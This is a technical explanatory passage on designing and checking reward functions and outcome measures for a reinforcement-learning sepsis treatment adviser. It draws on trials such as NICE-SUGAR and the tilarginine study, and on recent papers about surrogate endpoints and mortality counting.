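Cardiology researchers developed the win ratio to avoid choosing weights. They list outcomes in order of importance, for example death and then hospital admission, and compare every patient on the new treatment with every patient on the old one. In each pair, whoever lived longer wins. If neither died while both were under observation, whoever stayed out of hospital longer wins. If that doesn't separate them, the pair is a tie.

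win ratio = number of wins ÷ number of losses

PARTNER had 179 patients in each group, which gives 32,041 pairs. The win ratio was 1.87, so the patient with the new valve did better in about 65% of the pairs that weren't tied.

The win ratio leaves out ties. A treatment that wins 3% of pairs, loses 2% and ties the rest has a ratio of 1.5, and so does one that wins 60% and loses 40%. Pocock and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the win difference, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. It is 1 percentage point for the first treatment and 20 for the second.

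Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, also object that a win counts the same whichever outcome in the list decides it. For a treatment policy this is the more serious problem. When policies A and B are compared, only A's patient survives in 19.2% of pairs and only B's in 15.2%. Both survive in 60.8%, and support-free days decide those pairs. If B's patient has more of them in 60% of those pairs, B wins 51.7% of all pairs and A wins 43.5%. The win ratio is then 1.19 in B's favour, even though death is compared first in every pair. A would come out ahead only if B's patient had more support-free days in fewer than about 53% of the pairs where both survive.

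Over a whole trial, a treatment's wins on minor outcomes can outweigh its losses on survival. The usual description of the method, that no number of lesser events can make up for a more serious one, is true only within a single pair of patients.

In two heart trials, a positive combined score came mostly from the lowest-ranked outcome. TRILUMINATE tested a clip for a leaking heart valve in 350 patients and reported a win ratio of 1.48. The win difference was 0.8 points for death or valve surgery, −3.0 for hospital admission and 14.4 for a questionnaire on symptoms and daily life, which patients answered knowing whether they had the clip. DAPA-MI, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin after a heart attack, had too few events for its original endpoint of cardiovascular death and admission for heart failure, so the investigators replaced it with a list of seven outcomes that ended with weight loss.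 The win ratio of 1.34 clearly favored the drug, mostly because patients lost weight, but the original endpoint showed no effect.

Someone also has to rank the outcomes. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* (2025) reports that most trials leave this to clinicians, although patients and doctors differ over what matters most. The *REACT SHOCK trial protocol and analysis plan* (2025), for a trial of blood-pressure targets in shock, ranks 11 outcomes in a list close to what the sepsis adviser would need. Cardiac arrest is fourth, below two kinds of stroke, but moves up to second in an analysis used to check the result. Even ranking death first is open to argument for patients left severely dependent, as *Hierarchical composite outcomes in acute ischaemic stroke with large infarct* (2026) acknowledges.

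### Desirability of outcome ranking

Desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) gives each patient one overall grade for benefits and harms together. Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025) show why this is worth doing in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*. A drug might cure 50 of 100 patients and seriously harm 50. If the same 50 patients were both cured and harmed, nobody benefited without serious harm. If the other 50 were harmed, half the patients did well. Separate totals for cure and harm are the same in both cases.

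A typical scale runs from alive with no bad events, through alive with one, two or three, down to dead. Researchers then compare all pairs across the two groups:

DOOR probability = (number of better results + half the number of ties) ÷ number of pairs

A DOOR probability of 50% means that neither treatment tends to give the better result. Small benefits can add up on this scale. In a reanalysis of a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19, all the components favoured the drug, although none differed clearly between the groups, and the DOOR probability was 53.3% (95% confidence interval 50.8% to 55.9%).

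Opposite effects can cancel out in a combined score, though. In a trial of two antibiotics for urinary infections, doripenem led to 86 fewer failures of clinical response per 1,000 patients than levofloxacin, but 48 more infectious complications. The DOOR probability was 51.0%, close to the 50% that would indicate no overall difference. This scale counts a failed response, a complication and a serious side effect as equally bad, which agrees with a survey of clinicians but may not suit every patient.

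Tie-breakers can do more damage. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that the most common one is the length of antibiotic treatment, with shorter counting as better. The *Study protocol for a randomized clinical trial to assess 7 versus 14-days* of antibiotics uses this tie-breaker in its primary endpoint. Suppose that in each group 80% of patients were cured without incident and 20% died. If everyone took the course as planned, the 7-day group would win every tie and score 84%, even though patients fared the same in both groups. The protocol includes a secondary analysis without the tie-breaker, which would reveal this.

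The DOOR probability and the win ratio both compare groups, so neither directly gives the adviser a reward for one patient. Developers could use them to compare a finished version of the adviser with the old one. They could also use what Hamasaki and colleagues call partial credit, which gives a patient 100 for the best level, 0 for death, and a grade chosen by patients or clinicians for each level between. This method requires weights again, but makes them explicit. Hamasaki and colleagues plot the result for many sets of grades and mark the boundary where the preferred treatment changes. For policies A and B, that boundary is the −20 in the table.

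### Training on pain alone, and on pain and death

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, tested what happens when a reward leaves death out. They used a public database, MIMIC-IV, with records of 47,144 intensive-care stays by 30,087 adults. Their program recommended hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative (propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine) from vital signs, laboratory results and reported pain. For a whole stay, the reward adds up to:

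reward = −*w*₁ × (average pain, as a share of the maximum) − *w*₂ × (1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge)

One policy was trained with *w*₂ set to zero, so only pain counted. For the other, *w*₂ was ten times *w*₁, so one death counted as much as ten entire stays at maximum pain. Training also penalised both policies for choosing doses far from those doctors had given.

The researchers tested both policies on the 20% of stays they had kept out of training, measuring how closely the doctors' doses had matched each policy's recommendations. Neither policy was used to treat patients. Patients were somewhat more likely to die when their doses were closer to the pain-only policy's recommendations (a correlation of 0.119, on a scale from −1 to 1), and less likely to die when their doses were closer to the joint policy's (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other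 illnesses. As the number of other illnesses increased, the pain-only policy shifted towards more opioid and less propofol than the doctors had given, while the joint policy shifted towards less opioid and more propofol.

This fits the worry that a program rewarded only for comfort will choose doses associated with more deaths. It is weak evidence that the joint policy would save lives, because the findings are observational and the researchers call them preliminary. The patients whose treatment resembled the joint policy may simply have been less ill. Agreement with the joint policy was also associated with lower pain, and more strongly than agreement with the policy designed only to reduce pain, which suggests such a difference between patients. The data came from one database, and the researchers left formal off-policy evaluation for later work.

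The study also provides little evidence about how heavily to weight a death, because it reports results for only two weights, zero and ten. The researchers chose ten, along with other technical settings, using measures of how well the networks predicted, and those measures can't show whether a weight is fair.

The ratio was also lower than ten to one early in a stay, because the program discounted future rewards by 1% for each hour of delay and applied the penalty for death only in the final hour. Measured from the first hour, the published settings give a ratio of about 5 to 1 for a five-day stay and about 2.4 to 1 for a ten-day stay. Anyone who approves a reward should ask for the discount as well as the weights.

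### Weights, limits or a choice of policies

A weighted sum counts every improvement, however small, and anyone can inspect the weights and argue about them. But enough small benefits will always outweigh a death, and the same weights apply to a 30-year-old who wants every chance of survival and an 84-year-old who doesn't.

The hospital could instead set a hard limit on harm. Developers would consider only policies under which no more than 20% of patients die, and look for the one with the most support-free days. This would rule out Policy B, however quickly its survivors recover. Doctors and patients can understand this rule without arithmetic, and it suits injuries that a hospital would refuse to accept in exchange for convenience.

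But a limit on deaths still involves a moral judgement, because rejecting B in favour of A treats one death as worse than the loss of 20 support-free days. It also ignores differences in death rates among policies that meet the limit. If both policies met it, one with 20% deaths and an average of 18.1 support-free days would beat one with 15% deaths and an average of 18.

Limits are also hard to apply when numbers are small. Serpa and colleagues tested a strict version, in which a treatment gets no credit for shorter ventilation if its group has even one more death than an equally large comparison group. In one set of simulations, the treatment shortened ventilation from 8 days to 5 without changing the true death rate of 15%. The strict rule detected the benefit in 52% of trials, against 96% for an ordinary ranking test, because the treated group had more deaths by chance in about half the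 trials. A looser limit would reject fewer good treatments but accept more harmful ones.

A third approach is to train several policies with different penalties for death and show clinicians the dose recommended under each. This allows for differences in what patients want, and if the doses are all the same, clinicians can see that the choice of penalty makes no difference. In septic shock, however, the patient often can't speak and the doctor has only minutes to decide. The choice would tend to fall to whoever is on duty, so two similar patients could get different treatment depending on who treats them. Each policy would also need its own evidence, which would be hard to gather in a hospital that sees only 1,000 such patients a year.

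For the sepsis adviser, it seems better to combine a weighted score that states how much a death counts with a limit on deaths that no new version may exceed than to use either alone. The score would reward improvements within the limit, and the limit would guard against a badly chosen weight for death. The range of policies would be most useful earlier, when patients and clinicians meet to choose that weight and can see how many deaths and days on machines each choice is likely to bring.

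## Using early signs when the final outcome comes late

A score that includes 90-day survival stays incomplete for three months, while the hospital keeps treating new patients. When the result arrives, it doesn't show which decision produced it.

The 68-year-old woman with pneumonia received a series of doses, but the death register shows only whether she was alive on day 90. Credit assignment is the task of working out which decisions deserve credit or blame for the outcome. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used intensive-care records up to 80 hours long. Most researchers divide such records into 4-hour steps, which gives up to 20 decisions per patient, each with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The program receives 100 points at the end if the patient survived and nothing otherwise. With 1-hour steps, there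 are up to 80 decisions per patient but still only one final reward.

A program can partly work around a late outcome by comparing patient records. If many patients in similar states received different doses, it can estimate which dose led to states from which more patients survived, and work backwards from there. This takes many records, and chance distorts the estimates when there are few. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, call the result "superstitious learning".

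They also defend judging treatment by whether patients die before leaving intensive care, rather than within 90 days. They argue that a program penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might learn that stabilising patients and sending them home is a mistake. That could happen, but a program that counted only deaths before discharge would miss the later deaths that made plan A the worse choice in the invented trial.

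Developers therefore look for a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. Blood pressure responds within minutes and lactate within hours, so the change can be measured soon after the dose that may have caused it. But a treatment can improve the measurement without helping the patient.

### When an early sign can stand in for survival

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the early sign and *T* for the true outcome. The early sign must help to predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

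P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

In words, once you know a patient's early sign, knowing which treatment she had doesn't help you predict her chance of survival any better. Any effect the treatment has on survival must show up in the early sign.

Suppose the hospital runs a trial in which 500 patients get a new vasopressor and 500 get usual care. The early sign is whether blood pressure reaches its target within six hours. The table shows two possible results.

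| | Usual care | New drug, criterion met | New drug, criterion not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 300, of whom 30 die (10%) | 400, of whom 40 die (10%) | 400, of whom 72 die (18%) |
| Missed the target | 200, of whom 70 die (35%) | 100, of whom 35 die (35%) | 100, of whom 43 die (43%) |
| All deaths | 100 (20%) | 75 (15%) | 115 (23%) |

The drug brings the same number of patients to the target in both cases, but it saves 25 lives in one and causes 15 additional deaths in the other. Even in the last column, patients who reach the target do far better than patients who miss it, so a strong link between blood pressure and survival does not make blood pressure a valid surrogate. Doctors knew long before these methods that patients with very low pressure tend to die, but that does not establish whether raising the pressure with this drug helps them survive.

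The criterion is hard to check because it needs trials that recorded both the early sign and the final outcome, and a small trial can miss a real difference. Sorting patients by their blood pressure after treatment also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, because a patient who reached the target only with the drug's help may have been sicker than one who reached it without the drug. A surrogate that works for one treatment may also fail for another. For example, blood pressure might predict the benefit of antibiotics fairly well but be a poor guide for vasopressors.

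Learning makes this worse. A conventional trial tests a treatment that somebody had reason to think would help, but a program trained on blood pressure searches all 25 combinations for the one that raises blood pressure most, even if it doesn't help the patient.

### Three trials in which the early sign misled

Patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure that sepsis often causes, need a ventilator. For years doctors set it to give large breaths, which maintained gas exchange better, according to ARDSNet (2003), the research network that tested the practice. But experiments had suggested that overstretching might injure the lungs. The network's trial, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), randomly assigned 861 patients to initial breath volumes of 12 or 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight.

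In a trial described in Relias Media's *Ventilator Use in Acute Lung Injury and Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, patients given smaller breaths needed more oxygen and more pressure from the ventilator in the first several days than patients given larger breaths. But fewer of them died before they could go home breathing without help (31.0% versus 39.8%), and the investigators stopped the trial early because of the benefit. A program rewarded for good oxygen levels in the first days would have kept the larger breaths, and about nine more of every 100 patients it treated would have died.

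Blood sugar was misleading in the other direction. Because high blood sugar is common in intensive care and patients who have it die more often, many professional bodies recommended lowering it with insulin. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) tested this in the NICE-SUGAR trial, which randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals to a target of 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre or a looser target of 180 or less. The tight target did lower blood sugar, to an average of 115 compared with 144 in the other group.

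By day 90, 829 of 3,010 patients (27.5%) had died under tight blood sugar control and 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) under the looser target. The result points to harm, though the size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.02 to 1.28). Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other. A program rewarded for near-normal blood sugar would have chosen tight control. A penalty for very low readings might have changed its choice, if the developers had thought to include one and made it large enough. Other early results would not have helped the developers, because the groups did not differ clearly in days in intensive care, on a ventilator or on dialysis.

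The third case is closest to the sepsis adviser. Tilarginine (546C88) blocks the body's production of nitric oxide, a gas that widens blood vessels and contributes to the low blood pressure of septic shock. An early trial, *Administration of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor NG-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride (546C88)* (Bakker, Grover and colleagues, 2004), suggested that it could help resolve shock. Doctors could hold blood pressure at its target with less of the usual drugs, but the heart pumped less blood and less oxygen reached the tissues. Blood pressure depends on blood flow and the vessels' resistance, so a drug that narrows the vessels can raise the pressure while the flow falls.

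The larger trial, *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004), enrolled 797 patients with septic shock in 124 intensive care units and used survival at day 28 as its endpoint. Of the 439 patients who received tilarginine (546C88), 259 (59%) died, compared with 174 of 358 (49%) on placebo. A program rewarded for raising blood pressure would have recommended tilarginine and kept recording the treatment as a success.

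These trials are famous partly because the early sign misled, so they can't show how often that happens. Many treatments improve both the measurement and survival. But the trials do show that an early sign can mislead in either direction, even when any intensive-care doctor would have considered it a sensible measurement.

### Rewards built from SOFA and lactate

Few developers now would reward blood pressure alone. A common choice for sepsis combines the SOFA score and lactate with a final reward for survival. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, give a typical formula, used by several earlier groups. At each step the reward is

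*c*₀ × tanh(number of failing organ systems) + *c*₁ × (change in SOFA) + *c*₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

and the last step adds points for survival or takes them away for death. The three weights are negative, so failing organs and rising lactate cost points. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which stops one extreme laboratory result from swamping everything else.

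Suppose *c*₁ is −0.1 and *c*₂ is −1. If the woman's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 over four hours and her lactate falls from 4 to 3, the program receives 0.2 points for the first change and 0.76 for the second. It learns from every step instead of waiting for the final outcome.

However, the formula has at least two weaknesses. One is that SOFA gives points for the treatment as well as the illness. On the original scale, low blood pressure scores 1, and a low dose of the vasopressor norepinephrine scores 3. A doctor who starts the drug early therefore immediately worsens the patient's score by 2, which subtracts 0.2 points under this formula. Stopping the drug improves the score whether or not the patient is ready. In the invented trial, the plan that saved lives was the one with the earlier vasopressor.

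The other weakness is that tanh caps the loss from a single large rise. If lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step, the program loses about 1 point. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the program gains 0.76 each time, or about 3.05 in total. Lactate is back at 2 after a dangerous episode, and the program has gained about 2 points. Nobody would deliberately design a score that favors this pattern over stable lactate. A learned policy may not exploit it, since its doses would have to be able to cause such swings.

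### Adding early rewards without changing the goal

There is a way to give a program early rewards that provably cannot shift its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell published the proof in 1999. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each patient state a number, with higher numbers for healthier states. Then add to the reward, whenever the patient moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the amount

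γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount for one step of delay. The method adds reward for improvement and subtracts the same amount for deterioration, so a loop like the one with lactate produces no net reward.

This works because the added rewards cancel. Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is minus the SOFA score, or 0 once the record ends. A patient whose score goes from 8 to 10 to 6 before leaving intensive care generates added rewards of −2, +4 and +6, which total 8. A patient whose score goes from 8 to 12 to 15 before dying generates −4, −3 and +15, which also total 8. Both totals equal the starting score, which no policy can change, so the added rewards don't affect how policies rank. With a smaller γ, the discounted rewards cancel in the same way.

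The guarantee depends on resetting Φ to 0, even though this produces a reward of +15 at a death, which looks absurd. Keeping the last SOFA value instead would remove that reward and give totals of 2 for the survivor and −7 for the patient who died. Those totals seem more sensible, but the final SOFA score would then be part of the goal.

The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- Φ depends on the patient's state and not on the dose just given. (Later work extends the result to potentials that depend on time or on the action, with extra care.)
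- The discount in the added term is the one the program uses everywhere else.
- Φ has the same value at the end of every record, whether the patient lived or died.
- The state includes everything needed to predict what comes next, which hospital records rarely manage.
- The original reward is still there, and already describes the right goal.

The last condition matters most for the adviser. This kind of shaping makes learning quicker, but it can't fix a reward that penalizes death too little. It leaves the best policy unchanged, but doesn't guarantee that a program will find that policy from a limited set of records. Depending on how good the potential is, it can help the search or misdirect it for a long time.

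### Death as the judge of a reward

Xu and colleagues think survival makes a poor reward. They borrow a distinction from work on evolution between the rewards an animal acts on, hunger and pain, and the result that natural selection depends on, how many of its offspring survive. On this view, mortality should be used to evaluate a reward function, while the program learns from something quicker and less noisy.

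The medR software uses a large language model to pick the measurements that matter for a disease and write many candidate reward functions. Each function rewards movement towards normal measurements, gives less weight to older measurements, and penalizes heavy treatment. The software then ranks the functions by how well their total rewards agree with past patients' outcomes. For survival, the outcome is a score based on whether the patient lived and how much of the time SOFA stayed near its value on admission.

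The medR study tested this on the records of 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on continuous dialysis. In off-policy evaluation for sepsis, the best medR policy scored highest at −12.4, compared with −45.3 for a policy trained on death alone and −54.5 for the doctors' own treatment. These scores don't measure lives saved, because they are based on a reward written by a different language model. A policy trained only on SOFA changes scored −13.1, only slightly worse than medR. In dialysis, the policy trained on death alone did about as well as medR (−35.0 against −34.7).

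The cancelling described above implies a deeper problem with the reward, which is that medR has replaced survival with a surrogate endpoint at about two days. The researchers acknowledge that the potential is medR's main reward, not an addition to one. Over a whole record, its terms cancel except for those from the first and last states, so the program can change its total reward only through the patient's condition when the record stops and the penalty for treatment. Their sepsis records stop 48 hours after diagnosis.

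That surrogate is checked against mortality, but only to see whether patients with higher reward totals tended to survive. Blood pressure in septic shock would easily pass this test, as would early oxygen levels in most groups of ventilated patients. The test measures whether the reward predicts survival under the treatment doctors gave, while Prentice's criterion concerns what happens when the treatment changes.

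It still seems a good idea to separate the reward a system learns from and the test used to evaluate it. This separation would protect patients if the test compared deaths under the new policy with deaths under the old one, preferably in a trial. None of medR's three tests did this, because all of them used past records. Xu and colleagues themselves call for prospective testing before any clinical use.

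### Learning a reward from doctors' notes

Tan and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that a reward for survival gives the same score to a patient who walks home after a week and one who leaves on permanent dialysis. Doctors record the difference in the discharge summary, the letter they write about a hospital stay when it ends.

A language model used the summaries for sepsis patients to grade each course from 1 to 5. Grade 1 is a sudden death that better care might have prevented, grade 2 is a death after a long or irreversible decline, and grade 5 is survival with a good recovery. Three clinicians independently graded 150 summaries, and the model's grades matched theirs about as closely as their grades matched each other's (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

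The next step turns a grade for the whole stay into a number for each 4-hour step. The researchers took pairs of patients with different grades and trained a second program to give every combination of state and dose a reward, so that the better-graded patient in each pair tended to have the higher total. If *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are the two totals, the model's probability that patient *i* had the better course is

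exp(*R*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*R*ᵢ) + exp(*R*ⱼ))

Pairs with a bigger gap in grades were given more weight, as were pairs whose summaries described the sepsis treatment in detail. The final data set had 25,370 intensive-care stays. The finished reward uses only measurements and doses, so the adviser can give advice without a written summary.

To compare rewards, Tan and colleagues trained a policy on each and tested whether patients did worse when their doctors' doses differed more from the policy's. For deaths in hospital, the policy learned from notes (coefficient 0.48) did about as well as those trained on death or on SOFA and lactate (about 0.50). It did better on recovery, where each standard step away from its doses was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first seven days. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

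The recovery result is less impressive than it looks, since a day on vasopressors can't count as a day free of organ support. The policy favours light treatment for less severely ill patients. Patients who got more vasopressor than it advised would have fewer free days partly by definition, regardless of the drug's effect on them. The researchers adjusted for age, SOFA, lactate and several other signs of illness, and they describe the findings as associations in past records, not as effects of the policy.

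A doctor who writes a summary also knows the outcome, so the same dose of fluid may look bold if the patient survived and reckless if the patient died. Grades based on these summaries can therefore carry the outcome bias that affects any judgement made afterwards. The instructions give some protection to the man of 84 who chose comfort care, because a hospice or comfort-care plan strongly favours grade 3, which is above any death. But grade 3 still counts as a poor outcome, and he would have disagreed with that too.

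### Measuring whether the patient got the right care

Another quick measure looks at what the staff did instead of how the patient responded. For example, it might record whether they gave her an antibiotic within an hour or repeated the lactate test. Quality researchers call these process measures. In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) compared process measures with death rates for heart attacks and concluded that process measures could reveal differences in care with far fewer patients, and therefore much sooner.

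Suppose a new version of the adviser at the invented hospital raises the share of patients who get a prompt antibiotic from 70% to 85%, and that a prompt antibiotic lowers a patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points. The overall death rate then falls by 0.75 points, from 20% to 19.25%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 240 patients (three months of admissions) to detect the change in prompt antibiotics, but about 88,000 (88 years of admissions) to detect the change in deaths.

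A process measure assumes that earlier research has shown the process to be worth doing. In 2008, professional guidelines supported tight blood sugar control, so a hospital could have used it as a measure of good care. A program rewarded for following those guidelines would have spread a practice that the NICE-SUGAR trial found harmful a year later. Such a program also can't discover anything better than the guideline, which removes much of the reason for learning from outcomes.

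A study of AI Consult shows how much process and outcome can differ. AI Consult, which runs on an OpenAI model, checks a clinician's work during a visit and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without it across 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms.

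Patients reported much smaller differences. In the group with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and chance could easily explain that gap. The avoided errors could still have been harmful, because most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever happens, so a real benefit to a few would barely change these percentages. The reviewers also judged care from the written record, and a program that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. The study is good evidence that the program changed what clinicians did and recorded, but it doesn't establish how much patients benefited.

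### Early signs as an alarm

Early signs are still useful when a hospital installs a new version of the adviser and needs to know quickly if something has gone wrong. A much weaker standard is enough for that purpose. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest using surrogates as a "canary". If a model predicts survival at 30 days, the hospital can check how well it predicts survival at 5 days and investigate when that gets worse. They argue that such a surrogate need not meet the formal criteria for judging a treatment, because a false alarm is much less serious than a wrong conclusion about a drug.

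Some warning signs can be detected without outcome data. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without any change to the models. Outcomes took from 24 hours to 8 weeks to reach the record, depending on the system, and 3 to 14 days for the one that predicted sepsis. But the hospital could see immediately when a model was running with missing or late measurements. Increases in these accompanied, and sometimes preceded, a decline in calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the event happens.

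In the sepsis system, calibration worsened well before AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy. In the first six months, the calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.86, while AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. The slope later reached 0.69 and AUROC 0.75. These are associations in a single organisation, and Kopanitsa did not study whether patients were harmed. Missing data is still a good reason to investigate a system, because checking takes little effort and the fault is usually fixable.

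The absence of early warning signs is only limited reassurance. Monitoring blood pressure, for example, would not have alerted anyone to the problem with tilarginine. The sepsis adviser's hospital should therefore watch several things that could go wrong separately, such as missing lactate results, sudden shifts in the doses advised, injuries to fingers and toes, and deaths in the first week. Deaths in the first week are the most useful because each one also counts toward the 90-day result.

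Approving a new version on good early signs can cause more deaths than waiting for the final outcome. If the version would lower deaths from 20% to 18%, holding it back for 90 days means about five extra deaths among the 250 patients who arrive in that time. But if the early signs are wrong and the version raises deaths by 2.6 percentage points, as tight blood sugar control appeared to do, approving it means 26 extra deaths a year. The hospital might not notice for a long time, because NICE-SUGAR needed about 6,000 patients to detect a difference of that size, which is six years of this hospital's admissions.

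A worrying early sign should be enough for the hospital to go back to the old version of the system while someone investigates. An encouraging early sign can justify continuing a trial, but the new version should not replace the old one until the 90-day death data are available.

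## Measuring outcomes from hospital records

Waiting for the 90-day deaths helps only if somebody counts them correctly, and a hospital's own computers don't hold them all.

For example, a 71-year-old man is admitted to hospital with sepsis from a urinary infection. He spends six days in intensive care, goes home on day 14, and dies on day 41 while staying with his daughter in another county. A local doctor certifies the death and his daughter registers it, but nobody tells the hospital, so its system still lists him as discharged alive.

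*Lifting Hospital Electronic Health Record Data Treasures* (Maletzky, Böck and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that used the records of more than 150,000 patients at a university hospital in Linz, Austria. The hospital's system recorded only deaths that occurred there, so the researchers had to get data on later deaths from the national statistics agency.

To find a patient in a death register, a program needs something that identifies the patient in both the register and the hospital records. In Norway every permanent resident has a personal number, which makes this easy. Elsewhere the program may have to compare names, birth dates and addresses, and a misspelled surname can prevent a match. Unless someone checks, the program may then count a patient who has died as alive.

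The record of his treatment can also be wrong. Some bedside monitors in Linz stored their readings without a patient number, so the researchers had to match the readings to patients by bed and time. They also found a few cases in which someone had swapped a patient number with an admission number, and drug codes whose meaning changed on certain dates. If the driver's readings are filed under the next patient in his bed, the adviser will learn from a record that mixes two people's data.

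Researchers then protect privacy by removing names and shifting each patient's dates by a random amount. They have to link the records to the death register first, while they still have the names and real dates needed to match patients. In Linz, shifting the dates also hid changes over time, such as a new laboratory method, so researchers had to add any information that depended on the real calendar beforehand.

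### Death in hospital, at 30 days and at 90 days

Deaths in hospital are the easiest to count, but the count depends on how long patients stay and where they go next. Suppose that 165 of the invented hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients die on its wards and another 35 die after discharge, by day 90. If the hospital instead moves 30 of those 165 patients to a hospice and 15 of the sickest to a larger hospital before they die, its count falls to 120, even though every patient dies on the same date as before.

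| | Deaths in this hospital | Deaths anywhere by day 30 | Deaths anywhere by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 165 (16.5%) | 155 (15.5%) | 200 (20%) |
| After the hospice arrangement | 135 (13.5%) | 155 (15.5%) | 200 (20%) |
| After the transfers as well | 120 (12%) | 155 (15.5%) | 200 (20%) |

The hospital's own death rate has fallen by 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the real difference between plans A and B in the invented trial. The hospice arrangement didn't save anyone, though it may well be good care, as it would have been for the man of 84. Sending patients home earlier also lowers this rate if some of them then die at home.

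The damage is worse when death in hospital is the training label or the reward. Doctors often reduce treatment before a patient moves to a hospice, and the hospital then records the patient as discharged alive. A program trained on such records will count the survival as a result of the reduced treatment.

*In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality* (Law, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) compared the two measures in 2,551,743 older Americans who went to intensive care with sepsis between 2011 and 2019. About a third of those who died within 30 days died outside the hospital, roughly half of them in hospice care. Safety-net hospitals, which treat a large share of poor and underinsured patients, had higher in-hospital mortality than other hospitals (28.2% against 26.4%), but 30-day mortality was nearly the same (39.0% against 38.7%). Safety-net hospitals sent fewer patients to hospices, which probably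 explains part of the in-hospital difference.

A gap of that size is enough to damage a hospital's reputation. When Law and colleagues counted deaths in hospital, 174 of the 666 safety-net hospitals had a significantly high death rate. When they counted deaths by day 30, 88 of those 174 no longer had a significantly high rate. The new total was 136, so it must have included 50 hospitals that were not among the original 174.

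A count of hospital deaths misses more deaths for some illnesses than for others. Kristoffersen, Helgeland and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing hospital mortality*, linked Norwegian records of patients with heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures to the national registers. Among patients who died within 30 days, 11% of those with heart attacks and 51% of those with hip fractures died outside hospital. The average stay for a hip fracture ranged from 5.6 days at one hospital to 30.4 at another, so a count of hospital deaths follows patients at some hospitals for more than five times as long, on average, as patients at others.

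Transfers also make it unclear which hospital a death should count against. Suppose a patient spends 10 days in one hospital and dies after 21 days in a second. He died on day 31, so he counts as a survivor if the 30 days run from his first admission. If the count restarts at each hospital, he is a survivor for the first and a death for the second. Kristoffersen and colleagues propose dividing each result between the hospitals in proportion to the time the patient spent in each. Compared with that method, counting only deaths in hospital changed whether a hospital looked unusually good or bad for 18% of hospitals treating heart attacks, 25% treating strokes and 28% treating hip fractures.

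Counting deaths within 30 days is fairer than counting only deaths in hospital, but 30 days can be too short. In Norway, 7.8% of hip-fracture patients had died by day 30 and another 6.5% by day 90. But a longer window includes more deaths that the hospital could not have influenced. Death certificates listed the heart attack for 74% of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days, but for only 22% of those who died between days 91 and 365.

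The shorter measures still have some value. *Inpatient hospital performance is associated with post-discharge sepsis mortality* (Mohr, Zebrowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that a hospital's results during the stay are related to deaths afterwards. *Association of hospital performance based on 30-day risk-standardized mortality rate* (2018) reports that, in heart failure, hospitals with lower adjusted death rates at 30 days also had better survival one, three and five years later. But the adviser's developers want to detect a difference of a few percentage points between two versions, and a change in discharge habits can easily produce a difference that size. For them, deaths within 90 days of admission, wherever they occur, seem the best of the three measures.

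### Missing follow-up

A fixed window works only if every patient has reached the end of it. Suppose the developers install a new version on 1 October and extract the data on 31 December. The 250 patients admitted in those three months have had 45 days of follow-up on average. If 50 of them (20%) will die by day 90, the same rate as under the old version, perhaps 40 (16%) have died so far. The new version then wrongly appears to have reduced deaths.

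The remedy is to leave out anyone admitted less than 90 days before the extraction, with extra days added to allow for deaths that are registered late. Some deaths are registered weeks late, particularly when a coroner investigates. Without the allowance, the newest version will always look a little better than the old one.

Other patients can never be traced because they emigrated, were visiting from abroad, or can't be matched to anyone in the register. Dropping them from the analysis assumes that they died at the same rate as everyone else, and counting them as alive assumes that none died. With 20 such patients among 1,000 and 196 known deaths, the true death rate is between 19.6% and 21.6%. If the choice between two versions of the system depends on where the rate falls within that range, the hospital needs better follow-up before it decides.

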